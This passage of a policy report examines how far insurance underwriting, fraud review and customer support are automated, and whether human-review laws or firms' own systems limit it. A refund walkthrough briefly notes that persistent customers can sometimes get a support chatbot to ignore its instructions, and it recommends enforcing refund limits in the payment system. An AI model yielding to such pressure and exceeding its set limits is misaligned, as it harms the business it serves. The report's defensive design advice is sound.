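If the insurer's software had the same trade-off in every class of application, tightening the accuracy standard from 90 to 97 percent, with no rule on human review, would reduce the share of decisions automated by 47 percentage points. Keeping the 90 percent standard but reserving all adverse decisions for humans would reduce it by 26 points. The trade-off was measured on reading questions rather than insurance applications, and on a much smaller model than the leading ones, but a firm's own standard can still easily limit automation more than the law does.

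The share of decisions automated also depends on where the confidence score comes from. When Alves and Vermeersch asked the model to state its own confidence, no threshold produced even 90 percent accuracy, so the system could not accept any answers. Their classifier did much worse on unfamiliar questions. On six new sets, it could accept only 20.7 percent of answers at 95 percent accuracy, even with a threshold chosen for that data.

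Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found a similar effect in six document tasks of a kind common in regulated finance. When tools gave no confidence score, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of the output and had to check 100 percent of it. When Ahuja instructed the tools to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, and errors in the final output stayed within 1 percent in 17 of 20 configurations. The tools given these instructions were slightly less accurate than those without them, but they saved more work because reviewers could tell which output to check.

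Choosing the threshold with hindsight makes a system look better than it is. In Ahuja's tests, someone who already knew where the errors were could have reduced the checking to 40 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the threshold on one set of cases, testing it on another, and never relaxing it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the limits on both errors and review work, the system doesn't qualify to run on its own.

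It can also take insurers years to learn whether a decision was right. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied the same problem in fraud detection, where a payment may look fine until the cardholder disputes it. In Deng's design, software approves low-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones, and analysts decide the rest. The software may act automatically only where random audits with known outcomes show that it makes few enough mistakes.

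On a dataset of online payments, this method automated 84.4 percent of decisions, but analysts still had to review 24.1 percent of payments. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because analysts also audited some payments that the software had decided. Auditing 5 percent of payments led to more total review work than auditing 10 percent, because fewer audits provided less evidence and left more decisions to the analysts. Auditing 30 percent led to the most review work of the three, because the audits themselves took so much time.

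The evidence supported automatic approvals in all three of Deng's main datasets, but automatic blocking in only one. An insurer could likewise keep underwriters on declines because it can't yet show that its software declines the right people. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited cases without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. The invented insurer's software settles 600 declines a year, so underwriters would have to audit about seven months of them and find no mistakes.

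### When there aren't enough reviewers

A firm with a fixed number of reviewers can process only so many cases. In 1,000 hours, the invented insurer's underwriters could handle:

- 2,000 applications by hand;
- about 5,400 if they had to decide everything with the software's help;
- about 8,300 if they had to decide all adverse cases;
- about 9,000 if they had to decide declines;
- about 9,500 with no rule.

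Even under the strictest rule, the same staff can serve nearly three times as many applicants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point by comparing Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which treats faster processing as a way to do more work in the same time.

If applications keep growing beyond that, the result depends on the kind of review. Under prior review, the extra cases wait. Under monitoring, decisions take effect anyway and people look at a smaller share of them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for that share:

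checked share = share that machines can check + remaining share × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

If machines can check 20 percent of the output and staff can check half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The firm's automation rate doesn't change as this share falls, so nobody would notice the drop from that rate alone.

A firm that staffs for its average review workload will have a backlog in weeks when more decisions need review. In Deng's online payments data, analysts had to review 24.1 percent of payments on average, but more than 30 percent in about one period in eleven. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions, the average was 43.1 percent, and the share exceeded 50 percent about as often.

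An insurer with a backlog of reviews can clear it by hiring people, turning away customers or lowering the confidence threshold for automating decisions. Lowering the threshold is the quickest option, but it reduces underwriters' work only on the classes of decision that the law doesn't require them to review. A duty to review declines can therefore lead an overworked insurer to check its acceptances less carefully.

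### Finding the limit that binds

Comparing the automation rate with the legal ceiling shows only part of the picture, because some cases would go to a human for two reasons at once. For the invented insurer, the 10,000 applications divide as follows:

| Who decides, and why | Rule on declines | Rule on all adverse cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 73% | 63% |
| A human decides, only because of the rule | 6% | 16% |
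| A human decides, only because the system can't settle the case | 17% | 7% |
| A human decides for both reasons | 4% | 14% |

Under the rule on declines, repeal would raise the share of decisions automated by 6 percentage points and a perfect system would raise it by 17, so the software is the tighter limit. Under the rule on all adverse cases, repeal would add 16 points and a perfect system only 7, so the law is the tighter limit. The cases in the last row stay with a human unless both the law and the software change, so attributing them to either one alone would overstate its effect.

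If the actual rate is below the one the formula gives, the difference is the firm's choice. An insurer that automates 50 percent of decisions under the rule on declines, with software that could bring it to 73 percent, is voluntarily keeping 23 percent of its applications with underwriters. The firm's choices also affect c, because the firm sets the confidence threshold that the software has to meet. An outsider would need to know that threshold to distinguish the firm's caution from the software's limits.

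Comparing what a firm does with and without a review requirement helps show whether the requirement limits automation. If an insurer sends every decline to an underwriter in two states, but only one state requires it, the requirement probably isn't why the insurer uses underwriters in that state.

### The highest autonomy level each rule permits

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of software autonomy by the role the user plays. In this report, the users are the firm's staff at the decision step. The table gives the highest level each kind of rule allows and the legal ceiling on automation for the invented insurer's mix of cases.

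| Type of rule | Example | Favourable decisions | Adverse decisions | Legal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides every case | GDPR, Article 22, if no exception applies | Level 4, approver | Level 4, approver | 0% |
| A human decides adverse cases | California's SB 1120, for medical necessity | Level 5, observer | Level 4, approver | 70% |
| A human must be able to override | AI Act, Article 14 | Level 5, plus a power to override | Level 5, plus a power to override | 100% |
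| A human reviews on request | UK GDPR, without health data | Level 5, observer | Level 5, observer | 100% |
| People oversee the program as a whole | NAIC bulletin | Level 5, observer | Level 5, observer | 100% |

More laws of the second type are appearing. In 2026, Washington State passed one requiring a physician to review algorithmic denials, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*.

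Level 4 is enough for these rules only if the approver has real power. When a level 4 approver rejects a proposal, she chooses among the agent's alternatives, which may not give her the authority that British and EU regulators expect. She needs to be able to take over the work, as a level 2 collaborator can, even if she seldom does. On the stricter reading of the Texas law, the clinician has to be a level 1 operator who reaches the conclusion herself.

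Under the AI Act, a person's power to override a single output falls between levels 4 and 5. Article 14 also requires oversight to fit the risk and context. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the boundary between automatic and supervised action can't be one fixed setting for the whole system. A life insurer might let software issue small policies immediately but delay large ones so that an underwriter has time to intervene.

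Baum and Laux point out that a prepared overseer may protect applicants better than an approver who signs everything. A rule with a lower ceiling on automation therefore doesn't necessarily protect applicants better.

### Scoring the law before automating

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol for firms to run before they commit to automating a role. They work at the bank Santander's AI lab, but the protocol isn't the bank's official policy. The role must pass five gates in order. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The firm then scores four risks from 0 to 1: loss of knowledge that staff never wrote down, reduced resilience, regulatory exposure, and loss of public trust. Each score must be below 0.70, and their weighted average must be below 0.60.

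A role that passes every gate gets the result "automate", while one that fails the regulatory gate gets "hybrid", in which AI executes and a human supervises. The other two results are "preserve", which keeps the human role, and "augment", in which AI assists and a human decides.

The regulatory score is:

regulatory exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × cost of reversal

The consequences score covers how the role affects customers and whether it involves credit decisions or sensitive data. The jurisdiction score covers auditors, past sanctions and whether regulation requires a human, and is adjusted by country. The cost of reversal is what the firm would pay to restore human oversight, as a share of €500,000. For a British loan approval role, the three scores are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40. The total is 0.85, so the role fails the gate and becomes hybrid.

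If the loan is replaced with a life insurance policy and every other input stays the same, including the legal requirement for a human, the consequences score falls from 1.00 to 0.44 and the total to 0.62, because the role no longer involves credit. The role passes the regulatory gate. The legal requirement adds only about 0.16 to the total, so the other inputs can outweigh it. Even in Germany, which has the highest country adjustment, the same role would score only 0.66.

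The weighted average might still prevent full automation of the role, depending on its other risks. Even then, the result would be "hybrid", in which a person supervises the software. That arrangement is illegal if the law requires a human to decide before the decision takes effect. "Augment" would comply, but the protocol reserves it for roles that fail on public trust.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe a binding requirement for a human as "a hard regulatory constraint, not a soft signal", but a weighted score can't treat it as a hard constraint. A firm should first ask the yes-or-no question behind m, separately for each class of decision. The protocol scores whole roles, but the same underwriter may handle acceptances that software could legally decide and declines that it couldn't.

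The score makes more sense for decisions that the law currently leaves to software. The formula for the automation rate leaves out the possibility that a legislature will change m after the underwriters have left, while the protocol includes the cost of bringing them back. The protocol also assumes that regulatory exposure will rise by 0.05 a year and schedules a new assessment for when a role is due to cross the threshold. The insurance role at 0.62 would be reassessed in three years, although the law in the example already requires a human. The lab's software doesn't yet include these projections.

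The protocol also measures "automation debt", the share of a process's working time spent in fully automated steps. It issues a warning at 80 percent or more, unless regulation requires a human at some step. In the paper's example, a loan passes through five steps of equal length, and the law requires a human at the underwriting step. The other four are fully automated, so the share is exactly 80 percent, but the legal requirement cancels the warning whether or not the reviewer reads the files. If no loan can go out without the reviewer's approval, the process has an automation rate of zero.

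The lab's own experts set the weights and thresholds by consensus. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues do not yet have results comparing the protocol's recommendations with the outcomes of past automation decisions.

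## How far insurance underwriting is automated, and what holds it back

Insurers vary widely in how much of their underwriting they automate, and the amount seems to depend more on the product than on rules about human review. Software routinely prices car insurance in seconds and decides most British applications for life insurance. Specialty commercial insurers still have an underwriter decide, even though most human review rules protect individuals, not companies.

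### Motor and home insurance

A driver who wants a quote enters her age, address, car, mileage and history of claims and convictions. The insurer looks up further details, such as the car's specifications and claims she made with other companies. Some policies also use telematics, which is data about her driving collected by the car or a device in it. For a house, the insurer asks about its age, construction and rebuilding cost, and checks the address against flood and subsidence maps.

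A pricing model then estimates what the policy will cost the insurer. A common method is to predict how often similar customers claim and how much each claim costs:

expected claims cost = expected claims per year × average cost per claim

Suppose a typical driver makes 0.05 claims a year, at an average cost of £4,000 each. The expected cost of claims is then £200 a year. Insurers adjust this estimate for each driver with a generalised linear model, the standard statistical tool, in which each characteristic typically multiplies the estimate by a factor. If the factor is 1.8 for being under 25 and 0.9 for driving a small car, the expected cost for a driver with both characteristics is £324. The insurer adds its expenses and profit and sends the quote.

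None of this requires much AI. GDV's *Position Paper on the EU Commission Digital Package*, from the German insurers' association, argues that such models shouldn't count as AI, because people define their rules and the models generally don't adapt once in use. Figures on AI adoption are therefore a poor guide to automation. In its 2024 report on digitalisation, EIOPA found that 50 percent of non-life insurers and 24 percent of life insurers used AI somewhere in their business. A firm counted in those figures might use AI to detect fraud and still price every policy with a thirty-year-old formula.

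Separate acceptance rules pick out cases that the model can't price well, such as a heavily modified car, a thatched roof or a house that has already subsided. The insurer has too few similar customers to estimate likely claims, so an underwriter may ask for photographs or a survey. On a price comparison site, the insurer can also decline to quote without an underwriter reviewing the case, and the driver sees one fewer insurer in the results.

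Automating the underwriting of a £500 policy makes economic sense, because an underwriter who spent half an hour on each one would use up a good part of the premium. The insurer can also easily correct a mistake by changing the price at renewal, whereas a life insurer that misjudges an applicant may have to keep the same price for 25 years.

### Life insurance in the United States

An accelerated underwriting program usually screens applications by product, age and sum insured before assessing the applicant's health. The *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) by Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, covered 2024 applications to 30 American life insurers. On average, 59 percent of applications passed this first check, up from 42 percent in the 2021 survey. The share ranged from 15 to 100 percent across companies.

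Most of those applicants could skip the medical exam, but an underwriter still had to review their applications. Only 12 percent of all applications were eligible for a fully automated decision. Another 47 percent qualified for an accelerated route with an underwriter, and the remaining 41 percent went through traditional underwriting. These figures are averages for the companies that took part in two successive surveys.

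Even when an applicant is eligible for an automated decision, the software may refer the case to a human underwriter if the records raise a question, so the true automation rate was probably below 12 percent. But the survey left out "simplified issue" and "guaranteed issue" policies, whose applications have few health questions and are decided automatically. Including them would raise the rate for the market as a whole.

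The year before, Gen Re found that underwriters reviewed 83 percent of the cases eligible for acceleration and software alone handled the other 17 percent. In the 2025 figures, software's share is about 20 percent (12 out of 59). Because the respondents and questions changed, this suggests slow growth at best.

Once an applicant is eligible, the insurer collects records to replace the exam. *U.S. accelerated underwriting trends*, which Seeman and Herzog wrote for the reinsurer Munich Re, describes a survey in which insurers rated medical claims, prescriptions and electronic health records as the tools that protect them best. Interest in credit data and wearable devices had declined.

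A rules engine then applies the underwriting manual as a series of if-then rules. If the teacher reports high blood pressure, the engine prompts her for her last reading and any history of heart or kidney trouble. She might get the standard price if a recent reading was good, or a higher price if it was poor. If she doesn't know, the case might go to an underwriter. PolicyMe, a Canadian seller, uses more than 1,000 such rules, though most applicants answer only about 30 questions, according to Insurance Business' *Canadian life insurance goes digital*. Some insurers add a predictive model, which might estimate the chance that a full exam would have put the applicant in a worse class.

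Two thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey used a rules engine, a predictive model or both. The other third would have to buy or build one of these systems before any legal question about automating underwriting arose.

Insurers mostly want speed. When asked for their top three goals, 52 percent of insurers named a shorter time to issue and 34 percent named a lower workload for underwriters. The median decision took 7 business days on accelerated routes and 22 on traditional ones. Applicants also seem to lose interest while they wait. They took up the policy in 86 percent of approved applications on the automated route, 78 percent on the accelerated route and 63 percent on the traditional one. Healthier applicants probably account for some of that difference, because they are more likely to qualify for the fast routes and to like the price.

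### Life insurance in Britain

British rates look far higher. On UnderwriteMe, a platform through which financial advisers apply to several insurers, 85 percent of applications for life cover went straight through in 2024, according to the trade publication Health & Protection. The rate was 80 percent for critical illness cover, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a listed disease, and 62 percent for income protection, which replaces part of the pay of someone too ill or injured to work. The insurer L&G says in *Why the strongest claims outcomes are built long before a client ever claims* (2026) that over 80 percent of its applications go straight through and that it has 180 underwriters in Britain.

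These figures come from companies that market fast decisions to advisers, and "straight-through underwriting" is loosely defined. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, defines it in *Structure of the UK pure protection market for retail customers* (2025) as automated underwriting "with minimal manual intervention", which could include cases where a person looked at something. In the United States, the Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* notes that the industry has no standard definition and that only some insurers reserve the term for decisions made without an underwriter.

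The automated share also depends on which applications are counted. UnderwriteMe's data covers applications "submitted and purchased", and people who have to wait are more likely to give up. Suppose software settles 75 of 100 applications immediately, and 70 of those applicants buy, but only 12 of the other 25 do. The software has then settled 75 percent of the applications but 85 percent of the purchases.

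This effect is much too small to explain the difference between the two countries. If American insurers had approved the same share of applicants on each route, the take-up rates Gen Re reports would put the automated share at about 14 percent of policies sold, compared with 12 percent of applications.

The British cases that aren't decided automatically often wait for a report from the applicant's family doctor. Simons (2025), in *Underwriting a protection pinch point as 'unprecedented' backlogs found*, quotes an adviser who blamed delays on slow reports and, above all, a shortage of underwriters. One insurer had told the adviser of a backlog of 47 working days. Better software could shorten the wait for an underwriter, but it can't make doctors send their reports sooner.

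Income protection produces more of these cases than life insurance, where the insurer has to estimate when someone will die. An income protection insurer has to estimate whether a condition such as back pain or depression will stop an applicant from doing their particular job, and for how long. The applicant may also recover, relapse and claim again.

Automation can leave the people behind those cases worse off. Some firms told the FCA that straight-through processing can weaken competition for vulnerable customers who are harder to process. Insurers that all have to use the same questions on a shared platform also have less room to design products for unusual customers. In a consumer survey for the FCA's *Market study into the distribution of pure protection products to retail customers* (2026), 52 percent of policyholders with a medical condition had compromised on cover because of price,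 compared with 14 percent of those without one. The FCA's final report, *Pure Protection Market Study* (September 2026), proposes to improve access through existing frameworks, without broad new regulation.

### Health insurance

The Affordable Care Act stopped insurers in the United States from using medical history in individual health cover. The price now depends on the plan, the customer's age, location and family size and, in most states, whether the customer smokes. Software can calculate that price without human help, so the law made automation easier by removing the judgement that used to need a person.

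British private medical insurers, which pay for treatment outside the National Health Service, can postpone assessing an applicant's medical history until she makes a claim. Under "moratorium" underwriting, she answers few or no medical questions, and the policy excludes conditions she has had in recent years, typically the last five. Software can accept her immediately. If she later claims for a knee operation, somebody has to find out whether the knee problem began before she bought the policy. The insurer achieves a high automation rate in underwriting partly by moving this work to the claims department. The applicant can instead choose full medical underwriting, in which she discloses her history at the start and an underwriter may read it and exclude particular conditions.

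### Commercial insurance

A broker applying for commercial cover often sends a set of documents instead of a form: emails, accounts, a spreadsheet of buildings, a list of past claims and perhaps an engineer's survey. Software can extract the facts, compare the addresses with flood maps and suggest a price.

How much further underwriting can be automated depends on the business being insured. An insurer may cover thousands of cafés, so it can use a rules engine to issue standard policies based on answers about turnover and deep fryers. A chemical plant has few equivalents, so its underwriter might ask for new sprinklers, exclude one process, raise the deductible, or take a tenth of the risk and leave the rest to other insurers. Software that can only accept, refer or decline is poorly suited to negotiating such a contract.

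Two specialty insurers said in 2026 that they want people to keep making underwriting decisions. Mike Maletsky of Hiscox told Davis that AI gives underwriters far more information about each risk than they had before, which speeds up quotes and lowers servicing costs, but that an underwriter still decides. Justin Camara, who runs CFC's American business, takes the same position in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026).

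These accounts come from the firms themselves, which both sell expertise in unusual risks and so have a commercial reason to praise human judgement. But neither executive says the law requires his company to have a human make the decision. Davis does say the NAIC bulletin requires insurers to document how AI supports underwriting decisions "rather than replaces them". This overstates the bulletin, which doesn't require Hiscox to keep an underwriter.

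Camara also sees more business moving into "excess and surplus lines", the American market for risks that ordinary insurers turn down. States regulate prices and policy wording much less there. If regulation were the main reason for manual underwriting, this market would be a natural place to automate.

### What insurers do with generative AI

Generative AI that produces text could help with the emails and medical reports that rules engines can't read. EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 European countries about generative AI. These insurers represent an estimated 80 percent of premiums in the EU, according to a summary by the consultancy iason, *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). About 65 percent already used generative AI, and another 23 percent planned to within three years.

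Most of that use is far from automating decisions. Of the reported applications, 64 percent were internal tools, for example to extract data from medical reports, draft emails or assist underwriters. Most were still proofs of concept. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 84 of 957 applications, or about 9 percent, were AI agents. Of those, 49 dealt with customers and 35 with back-office work, and most were in early development. Insurers expected agents to spread in underwriting over the next three to five years.

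This survey measures insurers' use of a new technology, not how many policies software already issues. It counts as an adopter an insurer that uses a language model to summarise doctors' letters, even if its underwriters decide every case, but not one that issues every policy through an old rules engine.

In *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), insurers named data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff as the main hurdles. The compliance category combines the AI Act, privacy, intellectual property and insurance regulation, so the survey doesn't show the separate effect of a legal duty to review. Mitton and Smith interpret the results to mean that "human in the loop" remains a core principle and that insurers have little appetite for letting AI agents deal with customers unsupervised. For most of the products in the survey, no law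 requires a human to approve each case, so insurers largely follow that principle by choice.

### Concealment, large sums and reinsurers

The teacher says she gave up smoking four years ago. A blood or urine test would show whether she has used nicotine recently, but her prescription history probably wouldn't. An insurer that skips the test has to trust her, and some applicants lie.

Insurers include this risk in the mortality slippage that they estimate from holdouts and audits. Slippage of 10 percent means that an insurer expects 110 deaths in a group where full underwriting would have implied 100. About two thirds of the insurers that answered the question in Gen Re's 2025 survey put their slippage between 6 and 15 percent. Of those that answered, 79 percent build slippage into their premiums. Managing slippage was still among the top three goals for 45 percent. Gen Re's earlier analysis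 found that slippage had been rising in recent years and was 80 percent higher for men than for women.

Concealment by applicants also limits labour savings, because insurers check for it. In the 2025 survey, 59 percent of insurers used random holdouts. Among companies that could estimate the share, an average of 9 percent of applications went through that check, and for 11 percent, insurers ordered a doctor's statement after issuing the policy.

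Insurers choose to cap the sum that software may approve, which is sensible because mistakes on large policies are more expensive. The average application in the survey was for about $475,000 of cover. An insurer can spread a small pricing error over thousands of policies of that size, but it can't easily spread one mistaken acceptance of $20 million. In the American figures, 41 percent of applications went straight to traditional underwriting because of limits on product, age or sum, regardless of whether the software could have assessed the applicant's records.

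The insurer doesn't always make that choice alone. Life insurers often pass part of each risk to a reinsurer. The reinsurer may agree in advance to take its share of any policy that meets certain underwriting rules, up to a set sum. Above that sum, its own underwriters may want to see the file. An insurer could then need approval from a person at another company, even if its own software can accept the applicant and the law allows it. A major change to the rules engine may also need the reinsurer's agreement. Firms told the FCA that reinsurers prefer familiar risks and can be unwilling to support new products, and that this caution makes it harder for people with medical conditions to get cover.

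There is less evidence about liability and trust. An insurer is bound by what its software accepts, and a mistake on a large commercial policy could cost many times the underwriter's annual salary. Maletsky gives accountability as his reason for leaving the decision to a human, but he doesn't say whether he means legal liability, reputation or the discipline of having someone to ask about the decision.

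Customers for simple life policies seem to favour automation. An executive at UnderwriteMe told Simons that advisers have difficulty explaining medical underwriting to clients who expect an instant decision. Customers also seem to value human help with choosing a policy, since intermediaries made about 80 percent of British sales of these products in 2024, according to the FCA. But software can still approve the policy that an adviser helps someone choose.

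### How much of the gap is due to law

Human review requirements are only a minor reason why life insurance underwriting in Britain and the United States is not fully automated, though they may matter more in parts of the EU.

| Product | Rules on automating the decision | Reported extent of automation |
|---|---|---|
| British life cover, 2024 | Article 22, with restrictions on health data | 85% straight through |
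| British critical illness cover, 2024 | The same | 80% straight through |
| British income protection, 2024 | The same | 62% straight through |
| American individual life insurance, 2024 | No general duty to have an underwriter decide | 12% eligible for full automation |
| Specialty commercial insurance at Hiscox, 2026 | Few rules, since most customers are businesses | An underwriter says yes or no, by the firm's own account |

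The same data protection rules applied to all three British products because medical underwriting for each uses health data, yet income protection was still 23 percentage points behind life cover. The difficulty of the product is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the gap than the law.

In 2024, American insurers automated far less underwriting than British insurers, even though Britain still had the old ban in Article 22 and the United States had no such ban. American insurers could legally automate close to 100 percent of life underwriting, so nearly all of the gap between what the law allows and what they automate comes from their own systems, limits and caution.

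A rule that reserved refusals for humans would also have little effect on this. Gen Re's *U.S. Group Medical Evidence of Insurability Underwriting Survey Summary* covers employees who have to give health information for group cover. On average in 2024, insurers approved 70 percent of those applications and refused or postponed 19 percent. The rest ended without a decision because the applicant withdrew or never sent what the insurer needed. With a similar mix, a rule reserving both refusals and postponements for underwriters would still allow software to approve 70 percent of applications, far more than the 12 percent eligible for automated decisions in individual life insurance.

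Legal limits on when insurers can contest a policy may explain part of the contrast with Britain. American insurers usually have only two years to contest a life policy over a misstatement, so they have a strong reason to verify answers before they sell. British law sets no such deadline, so an insurer there can rely more on the applicant's answers and investigate them if her family claims, even ten years later. L&G writes to every customer after the application to confirm the details, which is much cheaper than sending a nurse. If this explanation is right, repealing every rule on human review would leave American life insurers about as cautious as before.

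In commercial insurance, too, the main limit on automation seems to be something other than human review rules. Article 22 of the GDPR can cover a sole trader but not a company, and the AI Act's high-risk list does not include commercial insurance. Specialty underwriters still decide by hand, mostly because each risk is large and different from the last.

In the EU, insurers' trade associations say a test in Article 22 limits automation. The test is whether an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. In a March 2026 paper on the Digital Omnibus, Insurance Europe, which represents national insurance associations, says that some data protection authorities consider automation unnecessary wherever humans used to do similar work, and that some accept a customer's consent only if she could have chosen a human from the start. It argues that this holds back both insurers and consumers.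 Insurance Europe's *Getting Data Protection Right in the Digital Omnibus* adds that inconsistent interpretations make the contract exception hard to rely on. GDV welcomed the Commission's plan to remove the strict test, saying it would support "efficient, scalable digital processes".

This is the closest insurers come to saying they would automate more if a particular rule changed. It is a lobbying position, and neither association estimates how many more decisions its members would automate. The associations also do not ask for an end to human review. Insurance Europe (2026) said the proposal would keep the safeguards in Article 22, in response to a critical report on industry lobbying.

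Insurance Europe's March paper also says that most of the AI systems that might fall into the AI Act's high-risk category do only preparatory work, such as extracting data, summarising documents and sorting cases. This weakens the complaint, because an insurer whose software only prepares files would have to build or buy a system that makes decisions before the necessity test could stop it from automating one.

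For European life insurers, the rules on health data may limit automation more than Article 22 does. Insurance Europe calls consent an unreliable basis, partly because a customer can withdraw it at any time. GDV says informed consent is "rarely practicable" and wants a specific legal ground for using health data in insurance contracts. Britain's Data Protection Act already contains such a condition, which may be one reason its insurers could automate so much under nearly the same Article 22. A German life insurer with the same rules engine would still need a lawful basis for using applicants' health answers.

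## How far customer support is automated, and what holds it back

Hardly any laws require people to provide customer support, so a company can usually automate as much of it as its software can handle and its customers will tolerate. Spain and California have recently passed laws that let customers reach a person instead of a chatbot, but only if they ask.

### A refund request, step by step

A customer of the shop from the earlier example writes that her $40 lamp never arrived and she wants her money back.

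The software first has to work out who she is and what she wants. She logs in or gives an order number, and a language model classifies her message as a missing parcel with a refund request. Real messages often raise more than one issue. If she adds that the last lamp she bought gave her an electric shock, that matters more than the refund, but a system that files each conversation under one heading could miss it.

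Next, the software searches the shop's help pages and internal rules. It gives the model the relevant passages, along with the order and the courier's tracking record, so that the answer is based on the shop's policy instead of what the model learned in training. The answer is only as reliable as the documents, and a search can turn up last year's returns policy or two pages that contradict each other.

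The model pays the refund by calling a function in the shop's payment system. The shop should enforce its $50 limit in that system, because a persistent customer can sometimes get a model to ignore an instruction. Some chatbots have no access to the payment system. They can explain how to request a refund, but an employee has to pay it.

Finally, the software closes the conversation or passes it to an employee. It would pass on an $80 claim, preferably with a summary so that the customer doesn't have to start again. It should also pass the conversation on if she asks for a person or if it can't find a rule that applies. If she stops replying, it closes the conversation after a set time, and the shop has to decide how to count it.

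### When silence counts as success

Companies usually report support automation as one of three rates, and definitions vary between companies. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee. The deflection rate is the share of expected contacts with employees that never happen, so calculating it requires a guess at how many people would otherwise have called or written. The resolution rate is the share of conversations that the company counts as solved without an employee. Some companies count only customers who confirm the problem is solved, while others also count anyone who leaves without complaining.

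Suppose 1,000 customers open the shop's chat. The chatbot solves the problems of 550, passes 250 to employees, and gives 50 a wrong answer that they believe. The other 150 give up, 50 of them after clicking "no" when asked whether the chat had helped. Three hundred customers click "yes". The shop estimates that its employees would have had 900 conversations without the chatbot.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
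|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 | 75% |
| Deflection rate | (900 − 250) ÷ 900 | 72% |
| Resolution rate, if silence counts as success | (750 − 50) ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Resolution rate, if only a "yes" counts | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| Problems the chatbot really solved | 550 ÷ 1,000 | 55% |

All 150 customers who gave up raise the containment rate, and 100 of them also raise the broader resolution rate. A shop that hid its "talk to a person" button would probably improve the first three figures. Counting only customers who click "yes" understates resolution, since satisfied customers often leave without clicking anything.

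One check is to count a conversation as unresolved if the customer comes back about the same problem within, say, a week. This misses customers who give up, and it also fails if the shop can't link a customer's chat on Monday to their phone call on Tuesday.

Containment is the nearest equivalent to the automation rate in underwriting, but many of the conversations it counts contain no decision at all.

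### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has published an unusual number of figures about the support chatbot it launched with OpenAI at the start of 2024. The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees* adds that the chatbot led to 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries than human agents did.

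Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. If those 700 jobs match the work the chatbot took over, it handled two thirds of the chats but saved less than a quarter of the labour. This is probably because staff also had work outside the chat, such as phone calls, and because the chatbot took the shorter conversations. If it also took the easier questions, that would help explain the drop in repeat inquiries, because someone who asks when a payment is due has little reason to write twice.

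Klarna had frozen hiring for customer service. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that service quality then declined and customers were dissatisfied. In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring human agents again, though no law required it to. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that humans would provide VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Sacra describes a plan to recruit agents from among Klarna's customers, who would log in when demand was high.

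Klarna's chatbot took on more work even as the company hired people again. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said the company had "overpivoted" on AI. Both could be right, since Klarna could automate more conversations while hiring people for those where quality had suffered.

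By June 2026, Klarna was using both AI and human agents. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chatbot handled about 1.3 million inquiries a month, the work of around 800 agents. That is about 1,600 conversations a month per agent, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3,300 implied by the 2024 figures. The chatbot may be handling harder conversations than before, or Klarna may have changed what it counts.

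The company's accounts don't resolve this. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $91 million, up $62 million in a year, but that result depends on the whole business, including lending.

Klarna's chatbot looked like a success because it handled two thirds of chats and repeat inquiries fell, but about a year later the company was hiring again. This suggests that these metrics aren't enough to judge whether automation has succeeded. Klarna's difficulties are a poor guide to what a chatbot can do now, because models have improved so much since 2024.

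### The right to reach a person

In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI could do everything a company's support agents could and that it "does not make mistakes". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes him but states that "everybody hates" customer service chatbots.

On 28 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that the committee had been considering, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a customer asks for a person, businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must try to connect the customer to one within 15 minutes, or give the customer an appointment within one business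 day.

The text of *AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026) is fairly lenient. It applies only during business hours and requires a "good faith effort", which companies can meet by using commercially reasonable standards. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. An early version would have required access to a person within five minutes. It exempts hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some utilities, but not insurers.

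The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. Unions complained of chatbots that get stuck in loops and leave problems unsolved. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), business groups objected to "significant operational and compliance costs" and warned that service quality would suffer. Since the union wants to protect jobs and the businesses want to avoid costs, customers' views are useful evidence too.

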